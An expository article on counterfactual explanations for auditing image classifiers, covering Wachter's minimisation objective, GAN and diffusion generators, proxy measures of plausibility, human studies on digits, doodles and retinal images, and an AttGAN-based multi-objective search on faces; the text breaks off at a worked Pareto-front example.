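# Human-plausible counterfactual explanations for auditing deep learning models

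## What a counterfactual explanation is and why it is used to audit a model

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input that a machine learning model classifies differently from the original. Comparing the two shows what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. In the usual example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which brought the idea into machine learning. The paper proposed counterfactual explanations for people subject to automated decisions under European data protection law, because these people could use them without understanding how the model works internally.

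For a model that classifies images, the counterfactual is another image. If the model detects smiles, the counterfactual might be the same face with the corners of the mouth lowered. When a person could find the altered image believable, or could produce it with an ordinary camera, it can also help audit the model by showing people without technical training realistic circumstances in which the output changes.

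A deep learning image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class, say 0.9 for "smiling" and 0.1 for "not smiling". Engineers fit its parameters to a large set of labelled pictures. The training distribution describes which faces, poses and lighting occur in these pictures, and how often. The decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes are equally probable. A counterfactual lies just across this boundary from the input it explains, called the anchor.

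The decision boundary of a deep network is too complex to draw. Even the toy network in the 2017 paper, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, had 941 weights, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 values that could change. Auditors therefore probe the model, often with only black-box access, which lets them submit inputs and view outputs but not see the parameters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks this as the weakest form of access to a trained model and argues that an informative audit needs at least that much. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more.

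The term "black-box" is used a little loosely. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists access to log-probabilities separately from black-box access. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser, 2020), which proposed plausible counterfactuals as an audit for non-experts, calls its analysis black-box although it uses the model's logits, the raw class scores from which the probabilities are computed. Scores let an auditor see whether a small edit moved the output in the right direction, which labels alone don't show until an edit crosses the decision boundary.

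### The search for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into a minimisation problem. In the form now common, the search looks for the input x' that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(f(x') − p)² + λ‖x − x'‖₁

Here x is the anchor, x' is the candidate counterfactual, f(x') is the probability that the audited model gives to the desired class, and p is the target for that probability, typically 1. The first term is zero when f(x') equals p and grows with the square of the difference between them. The second term adds up the absolute changes to all the features, so it penalizes every departure from the anchor. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

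This version comes from Seldon's *CF*, the documentation for a counterfactual method in the open-source library Alibi, and follows the 2017 paper only loosely. The original applies λ to the first term instead of the second. It also divides each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies, so that one point on a long exam does not count the same as one grade point. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) note in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* that images don't need this correction because all pixels share the same range of values.

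The user doesn't have to guess λ in either version. Wachter and colleagues raise their λ until the output is close enough to the target. The Alibi method looks for the largest λ at which the output is still within a set tolerance of p. Both methods look for the smallest change that brings the output close enough to the target.

Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, computes the score 2a + b − 3, and outputs yes when the score reaches zero. The anchor is a = b = 0.5, which scores −1.5. Raising a by one unit adds two points to the score, while raising b by one unit adds one. The smallest total change that reaches the boundary is therefore to raise a alone by 0.75, to 1.25. Raising b alone would take a rise of 1.5. With a target score of zero, the objective above sets the rise in a at 0.75 − λ/8. At λ = 1 the rise is only 0.625, which falls short of the boundary, so λ has to be reduced before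 the result is useful.

The counterfactual also depends on how distance is measured. With straight-line distance, the nearest point on the boundary would have been a = 1.1 and b = 0.8, which changes both inputs. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes tends to change only a few features, and Wachter and colleagues chose this measure because an explanation with one change is easier to communicate.

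Suppose that a is a proportion, so it cannot exceed 1. Setting a to 1.25 still satisfies the formula, but no real input could have that value. The smallest plausible change is to raise a to 1, which supplies 1.0 of the missing 1.5 points, and to raise b enough to supply the other 0.5. Both inputs rise by 0.5, for a total change of 1.0. Requiring plausibility makes the change a third larger and alters the explanation from "a was too low" to "a and b were both too low".

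Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem in their first experiment. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search gave the race variable, which could only be 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced it to be 0 or 1, the search produced absurd grade averages instead, such as 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. It produced sensible results only after they rescaled the distance. For example, one Black student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 33.5 and a race of "white".

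That last statement is already an audit finding, since it shows that the network's output depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues, who introduced the method, warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the dependencies behind a decision. They also expected large-scale statistical analysis to be better than explanations of single decisions at uncovering systematic bias.

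For tables of grades and exam scores, a few limits on the allowed values remove most nonsensical counterfactuals, but no such list of limits exists for pictures. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) built a smile classifier with a known flaw, a response to arched eyebrows, and tested whether Wachter's method would reveal it on a face. The search changed the prediction with many small swirls across the skin, which a person cannot interpret and which did not show that the classifier was responding to eyebrows. The result resembles an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Wachter and colleagues had foreseen this problem and wrote that, in a search for a close possible world, being possible matters at least as much as being close.

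### Saliency maps, and the models that make the pictures

The older way to explain an image classifier is the saliency map, a heatmap that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. It shows where the evidence is, but not what about that region mattered or how the region would have to change for the decision to change. Cohen and colleagues applied three standard saliency methods to two classifiers, one for "big nose" and one for "pointy nose". The maps highlighted the nose for both classifiers, so they could not be used to tell the two apart. Counterfactuals did separate them, because edits that lowered the "pointy nose" score tended to raise the "big nose" score. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, treat the two kinds of explanation as complements, with the counterfactual showing the change to which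 the model responds most strongly.

The search needs a second model, separate from the audited one, to draw a pointier nose that still looks like a nose. This model, the generator, has learned what pictures of this kind look like. The 2020 audit used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and the discriminator scores how real an image looks. During training, the discriminator gets better at separating real pictures from generated ones, and the generator gets better at producing pictures that the discriminator scores as real, until the generated pictures are hard to tell from those in the training set.

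A GAN is useful here because the auditor can search over its latent codes instead of over pixels. In the default version of StyleGAN, a well-known family of GANs, the code has 512 numbers, compared with about 200,000 in a modest colour image, and a small change to the code usually produces another believable picture. The search therefore has far fewer ways to produce implausible images. To edit a particular photograph, the auditor first needs a code that reproduces it, which can come from an encoder network or a separate search, and the reproduction is only approximate. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser also keep the discriminator after training as an automatic plausibility check, although it measures resemblance to the training pictures rather than whether people find an image plausible.

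Diffusion models reach the same end by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to real pictures in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a network learns to reverse the steps. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes how others have adapted this process to produce counterfactuals. At each denoising step, the procedure nudges the picture in the direction that lowers Wachter's objective, a weighted sum of one term for the desired class and one for closeness to the anchor.

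Diffusion models generally produce better images than GANs, but they are usually harder to search because their internal code is as large as the image itself, while a GAN's is a short list of numbers. The exceptions are diffusion models that add noise to a compressed version of the image. Goldwasser and Hooker add that the earlier GAN and diffusion methods they review do not guarantee that the counterfactual reaches the desired score.

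Using a generator also carries a risk, because it learns which features go together in its training pictures, and these may differ from the features the audited model uses. Cohen and colleagues raise this objection against methods that steer the generator with labels, and they include the 2020 method in that group. The objection has less force against the 2020 method than this grouping suggests, because its search tests every candidate on the audited model. But the candidates can only vary in ways the generator has learned to produce.

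### What the audit is supposed to achieve

In this literature, an audit is a search for realistic inputs that change a model's output, followed by a report of those inputs to somebody who can act on them. This meaning is narrower than the common one of a formal review by an outside body, with legal consequences. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2022), which extends the 2020 work, outlines who might receive such a report.

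Developers of a face-recognition login could use counterfactual explanations to learn which ordinary variations in a face make it fail, even without an attack, and could ask users for further proof of identity in those cases. Experts in a field such as materials science could examine alternatives without knowing anything about neural networks. End users could see where the model they rely on stops working. These cases are hypothetical, and the login case is the clearest example of auditing because the materials case is closer to design.

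Not everybody agrees that the inputs have to be realistic. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) starts with a scan that a classifier labels healthy and looks for the least evidence that would make the classifier label it diseased. Its method inserts pixel values from other images. The paper argues that an audit does not require clinical plausibility, because the object of study is the classifier and not the disease. This seems right for a developer who wants to know what the model responds to. In the invented example, a = 1.25 correctly shows that a has twice the weight of b. But it is much less useful to a person who wants to know when the model will fail, because they will never encounter an input with a = 1.25.

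Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser argue that people become familiar with a system by understanding the hypothetical circumstances under which it fails, so an explanation for non-experts should show them such circumstances. In their view, tests with adversarial attacks do not tell a user what to expect in a given application, and estimates of a model's confidence may mean little to someone who doesn't know statistics. The circumstances shown should also be ones a user could recognise, which the paper defines as a reasonable probability that "a human could generate them without resorting to a computer program". This condition allows a change of hair colour but excludes an invisible change to a thousand pixels.

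This argument has a gap that is easier to see in light of the later papers. The 2020 abstract refers to circumstances in which the model *fails*, whereas the 2022 preprint and its journal version, *On generating trustworthy counterfactual explanations* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2024), refer to circumstances in which the output *changes*. A changed output is not always a failure. If an edit turns a smile into a frown and the smile detector changes its answer, the detector has worked. The audit has found a failure only if a person would still call the face smiling, and telling the two cases apart takes a human judgement or some stand-in for one.

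The premise about trust is also an empirical claim about people, and the 2020 paper reports no user study to support it. Someone who sees a classifier change its answer over hair colour might stop trusting it even when it is reliable. Someone else might trust the model more just because the pictures look lifelike. A test would have to check whether people who have seen the counterfactuals rely on the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Asking them whether they feel they understand the model would be a weaker test.

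## What "plausible to a human" means and how it is measured

Under the 2020 definition, an image is plausible if a person could probably have made it without a computer program. Most later papers use the word for something easier to compute. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) groups methods by how they define plausibility. Some require a counterfactual to be close to its anchor, some require it to be typical of the data, and others require it to resemble a prototype, which is a central example of the new class.

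One drawing from their study shows that a change can be plausible in one of these senses but not in the others. A classifier mistook a quick sketch of a helicopter for a mushroom. Algorithms that look for small changes altered a few pixels, too faintly for anyone to notice. The result is close to the original sketch, but nobody with a pen would make that change, and it doesn't make the sketch look more like a helicopter. People drew rotor blades on it instead. That is a much larger change in pixels, but anybody can make it, and it brings the sketch closer to a prototypical helicopter.

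Suppose somebody spills coffee on the sketch and the classifier changes its answer. The stained sketch satisfies the 2020 definition because no computer was involved in altering it, but it is not close to the anchor, typical of the data, or similar to a prototype. A different, half-finished helicopter would be a poor prototype, but it would be typical of the data because the people who drew these sketches had only 20 seconds and left some of them incomplete.

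Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser depart from their own definition when they leave the plausibility check to the discriminator. Their generator can vary thirteen facial attributes. A person could quickly change some of these, such as hair colour or eyeglasses, but not age. In the 2022 extension, Del Ser and colleagues define plausibility as the likelihood of the counterfactual under the distribution of the input data, but they also keep the earlier wording about changes that look credible "without any computer intervention". The coffee stain meets only one of these two requirements.

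*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) explicitly interprets changes that are plausible "from a human perspective" as changes that lie within the data manifold, the small part of possible pixel arrangements that real pictures occupy. *DifCluE* (2025) also equates lying on the manifold with realism, and measures realism with a statistic computed from a neural network's features. Using this statistic may be harmless if it matches human judgments, but somebody has to check that it does.

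### Proxy measures for single images

The simplest proxy measures are distances between the anchor and the counterfactual. L1, which Wachter and colleagues use, is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an L1 distance of 7.84, and nobody would see it. Erasing eight white pixels, which could open a gap in a handwritten digit, gives an L1 distance of 8. The L2 distances are 0.28 and 2.83, so L2 separates the two edits, but the invisible one gets the lower, and therefore better, score. Hvilshøj and colleagues show with an example digit that a tiny adversarial change can score better than a proper counterfactual just because it alters the input less.

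Perceptual distances such as LPIPS compare the features that a neural network extracts from the two images instead of their pixels. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), a paper on explaining deepfake detectors, argues that LPIPS still barely responds to a small but decisive edit and responds strongly to a large but irrelevant one. It also points out that a lower distance is not always better. A distance of zero means the method changed nothing, and a very large one means it destroyed the image.

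Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser use the difference between the discriminator's scores for the anchor and the counterfactual as an objective in their search. Because the discriminator was trained against only one generator, it may react to traces that people never notice, or miss faults that they would easily spot. Its score is also not an independent check, because that generator was trained to raise it.

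IM1 is a ratio of reconstruction errors. It uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and that do this best for images like those in their training set. One autoencoder (AE_new) learns only from images of the new class, and another (AE_old) only from images of the original class. For a counterfactual x':

IM1 = ‖x' − AE_new(x')‖² / ‖x' − AE_old(x')‖²

A value below 1 means that the new-class autoencoder rebuilds the image more accurately. Errors of 2 and 4 give an IM1 of 0.5. Errors of 40 and 80 give the same score, though neither autoencoder may be able to reproduce the image. The ratio therefore indicates which of the two classes an image is closer to, but not whether it looks like a member of either. A companion measure, IM2, compares the new-class reconstruction with that of an autoencoder trained on all classes. Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that IM2 can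 favour methods that only remove information from the image. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics for explanations, adds that autoencoders can be sensitive to small perturbations, which makes the scores less consistent.

The local outlier factor compares how densely the data lie around an image with how densely they lie around its nearest neighbours. An image counts as an outlier if the data around it are much sparser than around its neighbours. Delaney and colleagues use ten neighbours and a version of the score in which higher values mean more typical. They find the neighbours in pixel space, where shifting a drawing a few pixels to the left can put it far from the original drawing, and a blurry average of images can be fairly close to all of them.

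Monte Carlo dropout runs a classifier many times on the same image, each time with different neurons switched off at random, and takes the mean and spread of its confidence. A high mean and a small spread are supposed to indicate a typical member of the new class. In an audit, this is somewhat circular if the scores come from the audited model, as they do in Delaney and colleagues' study, because an absurd image that the model assigns to the new class with full confidence would get an excellent score.

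### Proxy measures for sets of images

Substitutability measures how well a set of counterfactuals could replace real data for training a classifier. In Delaney and colleagues' version, a nearest-neighbour classifier learns from the counterfactuals and then labels real test images. The score is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy that 50 well-chosen real prototypes would give, which is 75.57% for handwritten digits. A score of 50 therefore means that the classifier labelled about 38% of the real digits correctly. A low score does not show which counterfactuals are bad.

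The most common measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A standard image network, Inception v3, turns every picture in two sets into a list of features. With μ₁ and μ₂ as the average features of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ as the covariances, which describe how the features vary together:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when both sets have the same averages and covariances, so a method that returned every photograph untouched would get a perfect score. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) notes that the FID is also too low for counterfactuals because they share most of their pixels with the originals. The usual remedy, described in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025), is the split FID, which divides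 the images into two halves, compares the counterfactuals from each half with the originals from the other, and averages the two results.

Splitting the data doesn't help if the features used to compute FID don't capture the problem. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that the standard FID can be insensitive to adversarial changes, and also reports a variant whose feature network is robust against them. Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting FID together with a score from additional classifiers, because tiny adversarial changes are less likely to also fool those classifiers. *Counter-DECEIVR* compares methods at equal FID by varying the editing strength of each, since any method can improve its FID by editing less.

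### What people draw when they make the counterfactual themselves

None of these measures involves asking people. Delaney and colleagues report that only about 7% of papers on counterfactual methods compare alternative algorithms in a user test. They had people create counterfactuals and used these as the standard for judging the algorithms.

The researchers trained one network on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and another on doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The networks reached 98.93% and 97.02% accuracy, which left 107 misclassified digits and 447 misclassified doodles. From these, the researchers randomly picked 50 digits and 30 doodles. Participants saw each image with its correct label and the network's wrong one, then edited the image with a digital pen and eraser "to help the program correctly label the image". Forty-two computer science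 students edited the digits and five edited the doodles, producing 2,250 human counterfactuals. The researchers told half of the digit group to change the images as little as possible.

Four algorithms were run on the same images. Min-Edit is Wachter and colleagues' search for the smallest change. CEM-PN also looks for small changes but uses an autoencoder to keep the result close to the data. VLK also pulls the image towards a prototype of the new class. It is named after its inventors, Van Looveren and Klaise, who also proposed IM1. Revise searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, until the prediction changes.

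On the digits, the students' edits were significantly larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK by both L1 and L2 distance. Only Revise made edits of similar size, which were larger than the students' by L1 and not reliably different by L2. Telling the students to change as little as possible made their edits smaller, but still larger than those of the small-change algorithms. People completed the shape or added a missing part, such as the helicopter's rotor blades.

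The table gives the scores for digits first and doodles second. Higher is better for mean confidence, local outlier factor and substitutability, and lower is better for the other two.

| Measure | People | Min-Edit | CEM-PN | VLK | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.94 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| Spread of confidence | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / 0.03 |
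| IM1 | 0.98 / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / 0.99 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| Substitutability | 50.05 / 55.98 | 42.72 / 41.29 | 43.17 / 41.46 | 49.25 / 45.85 | 45.76 / 49.42 |

The difference was clearest in the network's mean confidence, which was 0.94 for the digits that people had edited and 0.33 to 0.66 for those the algorithms had produced. People's counterfactuals also scored best on substitutability in both datasets. The researchers then measured how similarly the network treats each counterfactual and a prototype of the new class, and people's counterfactuals were again the closest.

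The local outlier factor gives very different results. On the digits, Revise scores 0.32 and people only 0.06, although Revise has the lowest mean confidence. Delaney and colleagues take this measure to confirm that people's edits are better grounded in the new class than minimal edits. People do score higher than Min-Edit and CEM-PN, but only by 0.02, and VLK scores slightly higher than people. Revise may lead because variational autoencoders tend to produce smooth images, which have many close neighbours in pixel space.

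IM1 barely distinguishes the methods on the digits, where all five values lie between 0.98 and 1.04. Revise has by far the smallest spread in confidence on the doodles (0.03), but its mean confidence is 0.16, so the small spread only shows that the confidence was consistently low. Its doodle scores also leave out the many drawings for which it found no counterfactual. Someone who had chosen a single proxy measure in advance could have concluded that Revise was the most or the least plausible method, depending on the measure.

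It is unclear how far the main finding carries over to audits. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, the doodle experiment was a pilot with five people, and all participants studied computer science. The methods are also older than the diffusion-based ones, so the study doesn't show how current generators would compare with people.

The task matters more, I think it is fair to say, than the sample.

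Every anchor was an image the network had misclassified, so the "new" class was the true one, and making it clearer was an obvious way to edit the image. An auditor often starts instead from an image the model classifies correctly and looks for a change that alters the prediction. The editing tool let students draw, erase and reset, but apparently didn't let them get a new prediction from the network. The students therefore couldn't tell when they had changed enough, whereas the algorithms could stop just past the decision boundary. This would explain part of the difference in both edit size and confidence.

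The researchers also averaged all human responses to an image before scoring them. This can't have exaggerated the size of the edits, because the average image is never farther from the anchor than the individual images are on average. But it may have made the human counterfactuals look more prototypical than most of the drawings were.

The study later appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The abstract of that version, which Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2024) reprinted, keeps the finding that people make larger, meaningful edits and adds an analysis of "explanation goals" to explain why people and algorithms differ. This fits the objection about the task, because what people draw probably depends on what they think the explanation is for.

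### Whether experts can pick out the generated image

Another way to test realism is to mix generated images with real ones and ask people to pick out the generated ones. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful…*, did this with altered images of the retina. They trained classifiers to detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes, in colour photographs of the back of the eye. A diffusion model guided by these classifiers then altered images of healthy eyes to look diseased, and the reverse. For comparison, they also made "sparse" counterfactuals, which use the classifier's gradients without a generative model.

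In each trial, participants saw two real images and one counterfactual, all of the same class, and had at most 20 seconds to pick the generated one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Photographs were used in 80 trials, half with diffusion counterfactuals and half with sparse ones. The results section reports four AI researchers and six ophthalmologists, but the methods section lists seven ophthalmologists. The 800 recorded answers fit ten participants completing 80 trials each. Some participants were also co-authors of the study.

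The participants identified the diffusion counterfactuals in 36.3% of trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 31.7% to 41.1%, which includes the chance level. Ophthalmologists identified the sparse counterfactuals in 90.4% of trials and AI researchers in 80.6%. The odds of a correct answer were 12.03 times as high for sparse counterfactuals as for diffusion ones (interval 8.45 to 17.40). The odds were also 1.82 times as high for healthy images as for diseased ones (1.30 to 2.57), possibly because the diffusion model smooths the image when it removes lesions and sometimes leaves traces behind.

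The method did less well on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. Ophthalmologists spotted counterfactuals more often than chance in all four classes of scan, including 66.7% of those meant to look normal. The method filled the cavities in diseased retinas with suitable texture but did not restore the thickness of the layers. AI researchers had 0.44 times the ophthalmologists' odds of a correct answer (0.33 to 0.60). This direction follows the study's text, although its table labels the ratio the other way round. Whether a counterfactual is plausible therefore depends on who is judging it, since a scan can look real to people who work with such images every day and still look wrong to a doctor.

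In a second test, to check whether the changes were clinically meaningful, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real photographs and 20 counterfactuals for diabetic retinopathy that would need a referral. They graded 81% of the real images and 78% of the counterfactuals correctly, an odds ratio of 0.83. The interval runs from 0.41 to 1.65, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference. The researchers had also chosen only counterfactuals that more than five participants in the first test had taken for real.

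### Ratings of the change itself

In both retinal tests, people judged the finished image. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) presents CounterEval, a dataset of judgements about the suggested change. It uses written scenarios instead of images, most of them adapted from counterfactuals that algorithms generated from tabular data on income and diabetes. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education is told that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary.

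The researchers recruited 206 people online to rate 30 such scenarios on eight scales, then excluded ten for careless or suspicious answers, leaving 196. The scale closest to plausibility is feasibility, which measures whether the suggested actions are "practical, realistic to implement and actionable". The scenarios' average feasibility ranged from 1.34 to 5.11 on a scale from 1 to 6, so people clearly distinguished between them.

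Raters may not have distinguished feasibility from other virtues. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings of feasibility, consistency, trust (the belief that the change would bring about the promised outcome) and several other qualities largely rose and fell together. Feasibility and trust were the best predictors of overall satisfaction. With the other ratings held constant, one more point on either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. All seven ratings together explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the five without feasibility and trust explained 58%. Rating patterns also differed with medical background and machine learning experience.

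Because such surveys are slow and expensive, CounterEval tested whether language models could predict the average ratings, sorted into low, medium and high. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Without any training on the ratings, GPT-4 reached 63%. After training on 80% of the ratings, two versions of Llama 3 reached 85%. But that training data included the test scenarios with their ratings on other scales, and ratings on different scales are strongly correlated. When whole scenarios were held out of training, the best accuracy was 81%.

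The drop was much larger for feasibility alone. The biggest Llama model correctly predicted 96% of the feasibility ratings when it had seen the scenarios before and 67% when it had not. It predicted only 50% of the trust ratings correctly on new scenarios. These figures come from six scenarios, and newer models would probably do better. But an auditor who wants an automatic judge of plausibility needs it to work on new counterfactuals, where the evidence is weakest. Accuracy in predicting individuals' ratings was also uneven after training, at about 90% for three of the four people tested and 66% for the fourth.

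### A realistic picture and a plausible change

Most of these tests measure realism, which is a property of one picture or a set of pictures. Plausibility in the 2020 sense depends on how a picture came about, which for an explanation means the step from the anchor to the counterfactual. A photograph of a different person is realistic, but it doesn't help explain a decision about the first person. In a similar example, CounterEval flagged participants who rated a change in place of birth as feasible. A person born elsewhere is realistic, but nobody can change where they were born.

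The retinal study shows how this can happen with images. When the researchers weakened the term that keeps the counterfactual close to its anchor, the method removed the lesions completely but also heavily altered the blood vessels. The vessel pattern is specific to each patient, so such an image might pass for a real retina but no longer show the same eye. The odd-one-out test could not detect this because the participants never saw the anchor. The researchers avoided the problem by making the term stronger, choosing its setting partly by eye.

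*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) tests for realism, but also checks, for example, that an image stays the same when no change is requested and that changes are no larger than necessary. These other checks compare the counterfactual with its anchor, but they don't establish that a person, an illness or a change of lighting could turn one into the other.

Plausible changes can also score badly. A sticker on a road sign or a coffee stain on a form is easy to produce but may be missing from the training data. Discriminators, outlier scores and FID all tend to penalise unusual images, so a search that relies on them may discard conditions that a user would want to know about. A direct test would show people the anchor and the counterfactual side by side and ask whether, and how, the first could become the second without a computer. Neither Delaney and colleagues nor the retinal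 study asked their participants this.

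## Searching for plausible counterfactuals with three competing objectives

Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser search for counterfactuals that look realistic, change the model's output, and alter the photograph as little as possible. They pursue the first two aims together because a search for realism alone would leave the photograph unchanged, while a search for a different output alone would probably produce an adversarial example. Del Ser and colleagues kept this framework in 2022 and tried it on footwear, buildings, animals, handwritten digits and three-dimensional objects as well as faces.

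### An editor for thirteen facial attributes

The framework needs a generator that can edit a face on request. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser used one that He, Zuo and colleagues had already trained for *AttGAN* (2017). Its training data was CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. The generator can edit 13 of the labelled attributes: bald, bangs, black hair, blond hair, brown hair, bushy eyebrows, eyeglasses, gender, open mouth, moustache, no beard, pale skin and age.

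A photograph's labels form its attribute vector a, a list of 13 numbers. An encoder compresses the photograph into a latent code, and a decoder generates a face from that code and an attribute vector b. If b equals a, the decoder should reproduce the original photograph. If b differs from a only in the eyeglasses entry, the decoder should generate the same person with glasses on.

Nobody has a large collection of photographs that show the same person with and without each attribute, so the editor cannot learn from correct answers. He and colleagues train it with three indirect terms instead. The reconstruction term compares the photograph with what the decoder draws when b equals a. The attribute term uses a separate classifier to check that the edited face has the attributes in b. The adversarial term uses a discriminator to check that the edited face looks real. The encoder and decoder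 minimise a weighted sum of the three:

100 · L_reconstruction + 10 · L_attribute + L_adversarial

He and colleagues also removed the terms one at a time. Without the reconstruction term, the people in the pictures changed identity. Without the attribute term, the editor returned the original face regardless of b. The most interesting result for an audit came from removing the adversarial term. The editor again left the face almost unchanged but added some noise, and the attribute classifier then detected the requested attributes. He and colleagues suspect that the editor had learned to make adversarial examples against that classifier. The discriminator apparently makes the editor draw blond hair instead of adding such noise.

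The training labels are all 0 or 1, but He and colleagues found that values in between produce gradual changes, such as slightly lighter hair. A search can therefore change each attribute by any amount.

Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser keep the audited model out of all this because they want to assume as little access to it as possible, and because the discriminator should judge only whether a face looks like the training pictures. This also means that one editor can be used to audit many face classifiers. During the search, the auditor needs only the audited model's class scores, not its parameters, gradients or training data. The only technical condition is that the model accepts images of the size the generator produces.

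The demands on data are much heavier. The method requires a generator and a discriminator already trained on images similar to those the audited model handles, and an editor like AttGAN also needs attribute labels for those images. In the journal version, Del Ser and colleagues therefore propose further work in fields where such labels exist.

### The three objectives

A candidate counterfactual is a perturbation δ, a list with one number for each attribute. The editor adds it to the anchor's attributes, b = a + δ, and draws the new image x'. The search then tries to make three quantities small:

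f_gan = D(x) − D(x')

f_adv = log p(x')

f_att = ‖δ‖₂

The objective f_gan measures implausibility as D(x) minus the counterfactual's score, where D is the discriminator's score and x is the anchor. If the anchor scores 1.2 and the counterfactual 0.9, f_gan is 0.3. It is negative when the discriminator scores the counterfactual as more real than the anchor. AttGAN's discriminator gives scores with no fixed range, so a value of 0.3 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of other images.

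The objective f_adv measures failure to change the output, and p(x') is the probability that the audited model still gives to the anchor's original class. Both papers define f_adv as the negative of a cross-entropy without naming the label, and the formula above assumes that the label is the original class. The value is −0.05 at a probability of 0.95, −0.69 at 0.5, and −3.0 at 0.05. The first term of Wachter and colleagues' formula grows again if the output overshoots its target. Since f_adv has no target, a candidate can always improve its score by moving further past the decision boundary.

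The last quantity, f_att, is the straight-line length of δ and measures change intensity. Adding eyeglasses moves one attribute from 0 to 1, for a length of 1. Turning black hair blond moves two attributes, black from 1 to 0 and blond from 0 to 1, for a length of √2, or about 1.41. Changing a man into a woman moves only the gender attribute, for a length of 1, so f_att treats it as a smaller change than the new hair color. Del Ser and colleagues mention that a measure of similarity between the two images could replace f_att.

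This oddity matters because the classifier audited in the two papers predicts gender. If the search raises or lowers the gender attribute, the editor draws a person of the other sex, and the classifier's changed prediction is correct. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser do not say that they locked this attribute. Locking it would have been easy. In *counterfactuals*, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) describe a counterfactual search on tabular data that lets the user name features that must not change.

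### Why the search returns a set of answers

Usually, no single δ is best on all three objectives, so the framework compares candidates by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates make up the Pareto front. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) also uses dominance to explain why a classifier treats a photograph as private.

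Suppose a search has produced four candidates, with scores rescaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Implausibility | Failure to change the output | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

B has a lower score than D in every column, so B dominates D and the search can drop D. A is a smaller and more plausible change than B, but it hardly affects the output. C affects the output most, but it looks the least real. A, B and C form the front because none of them dominates another.

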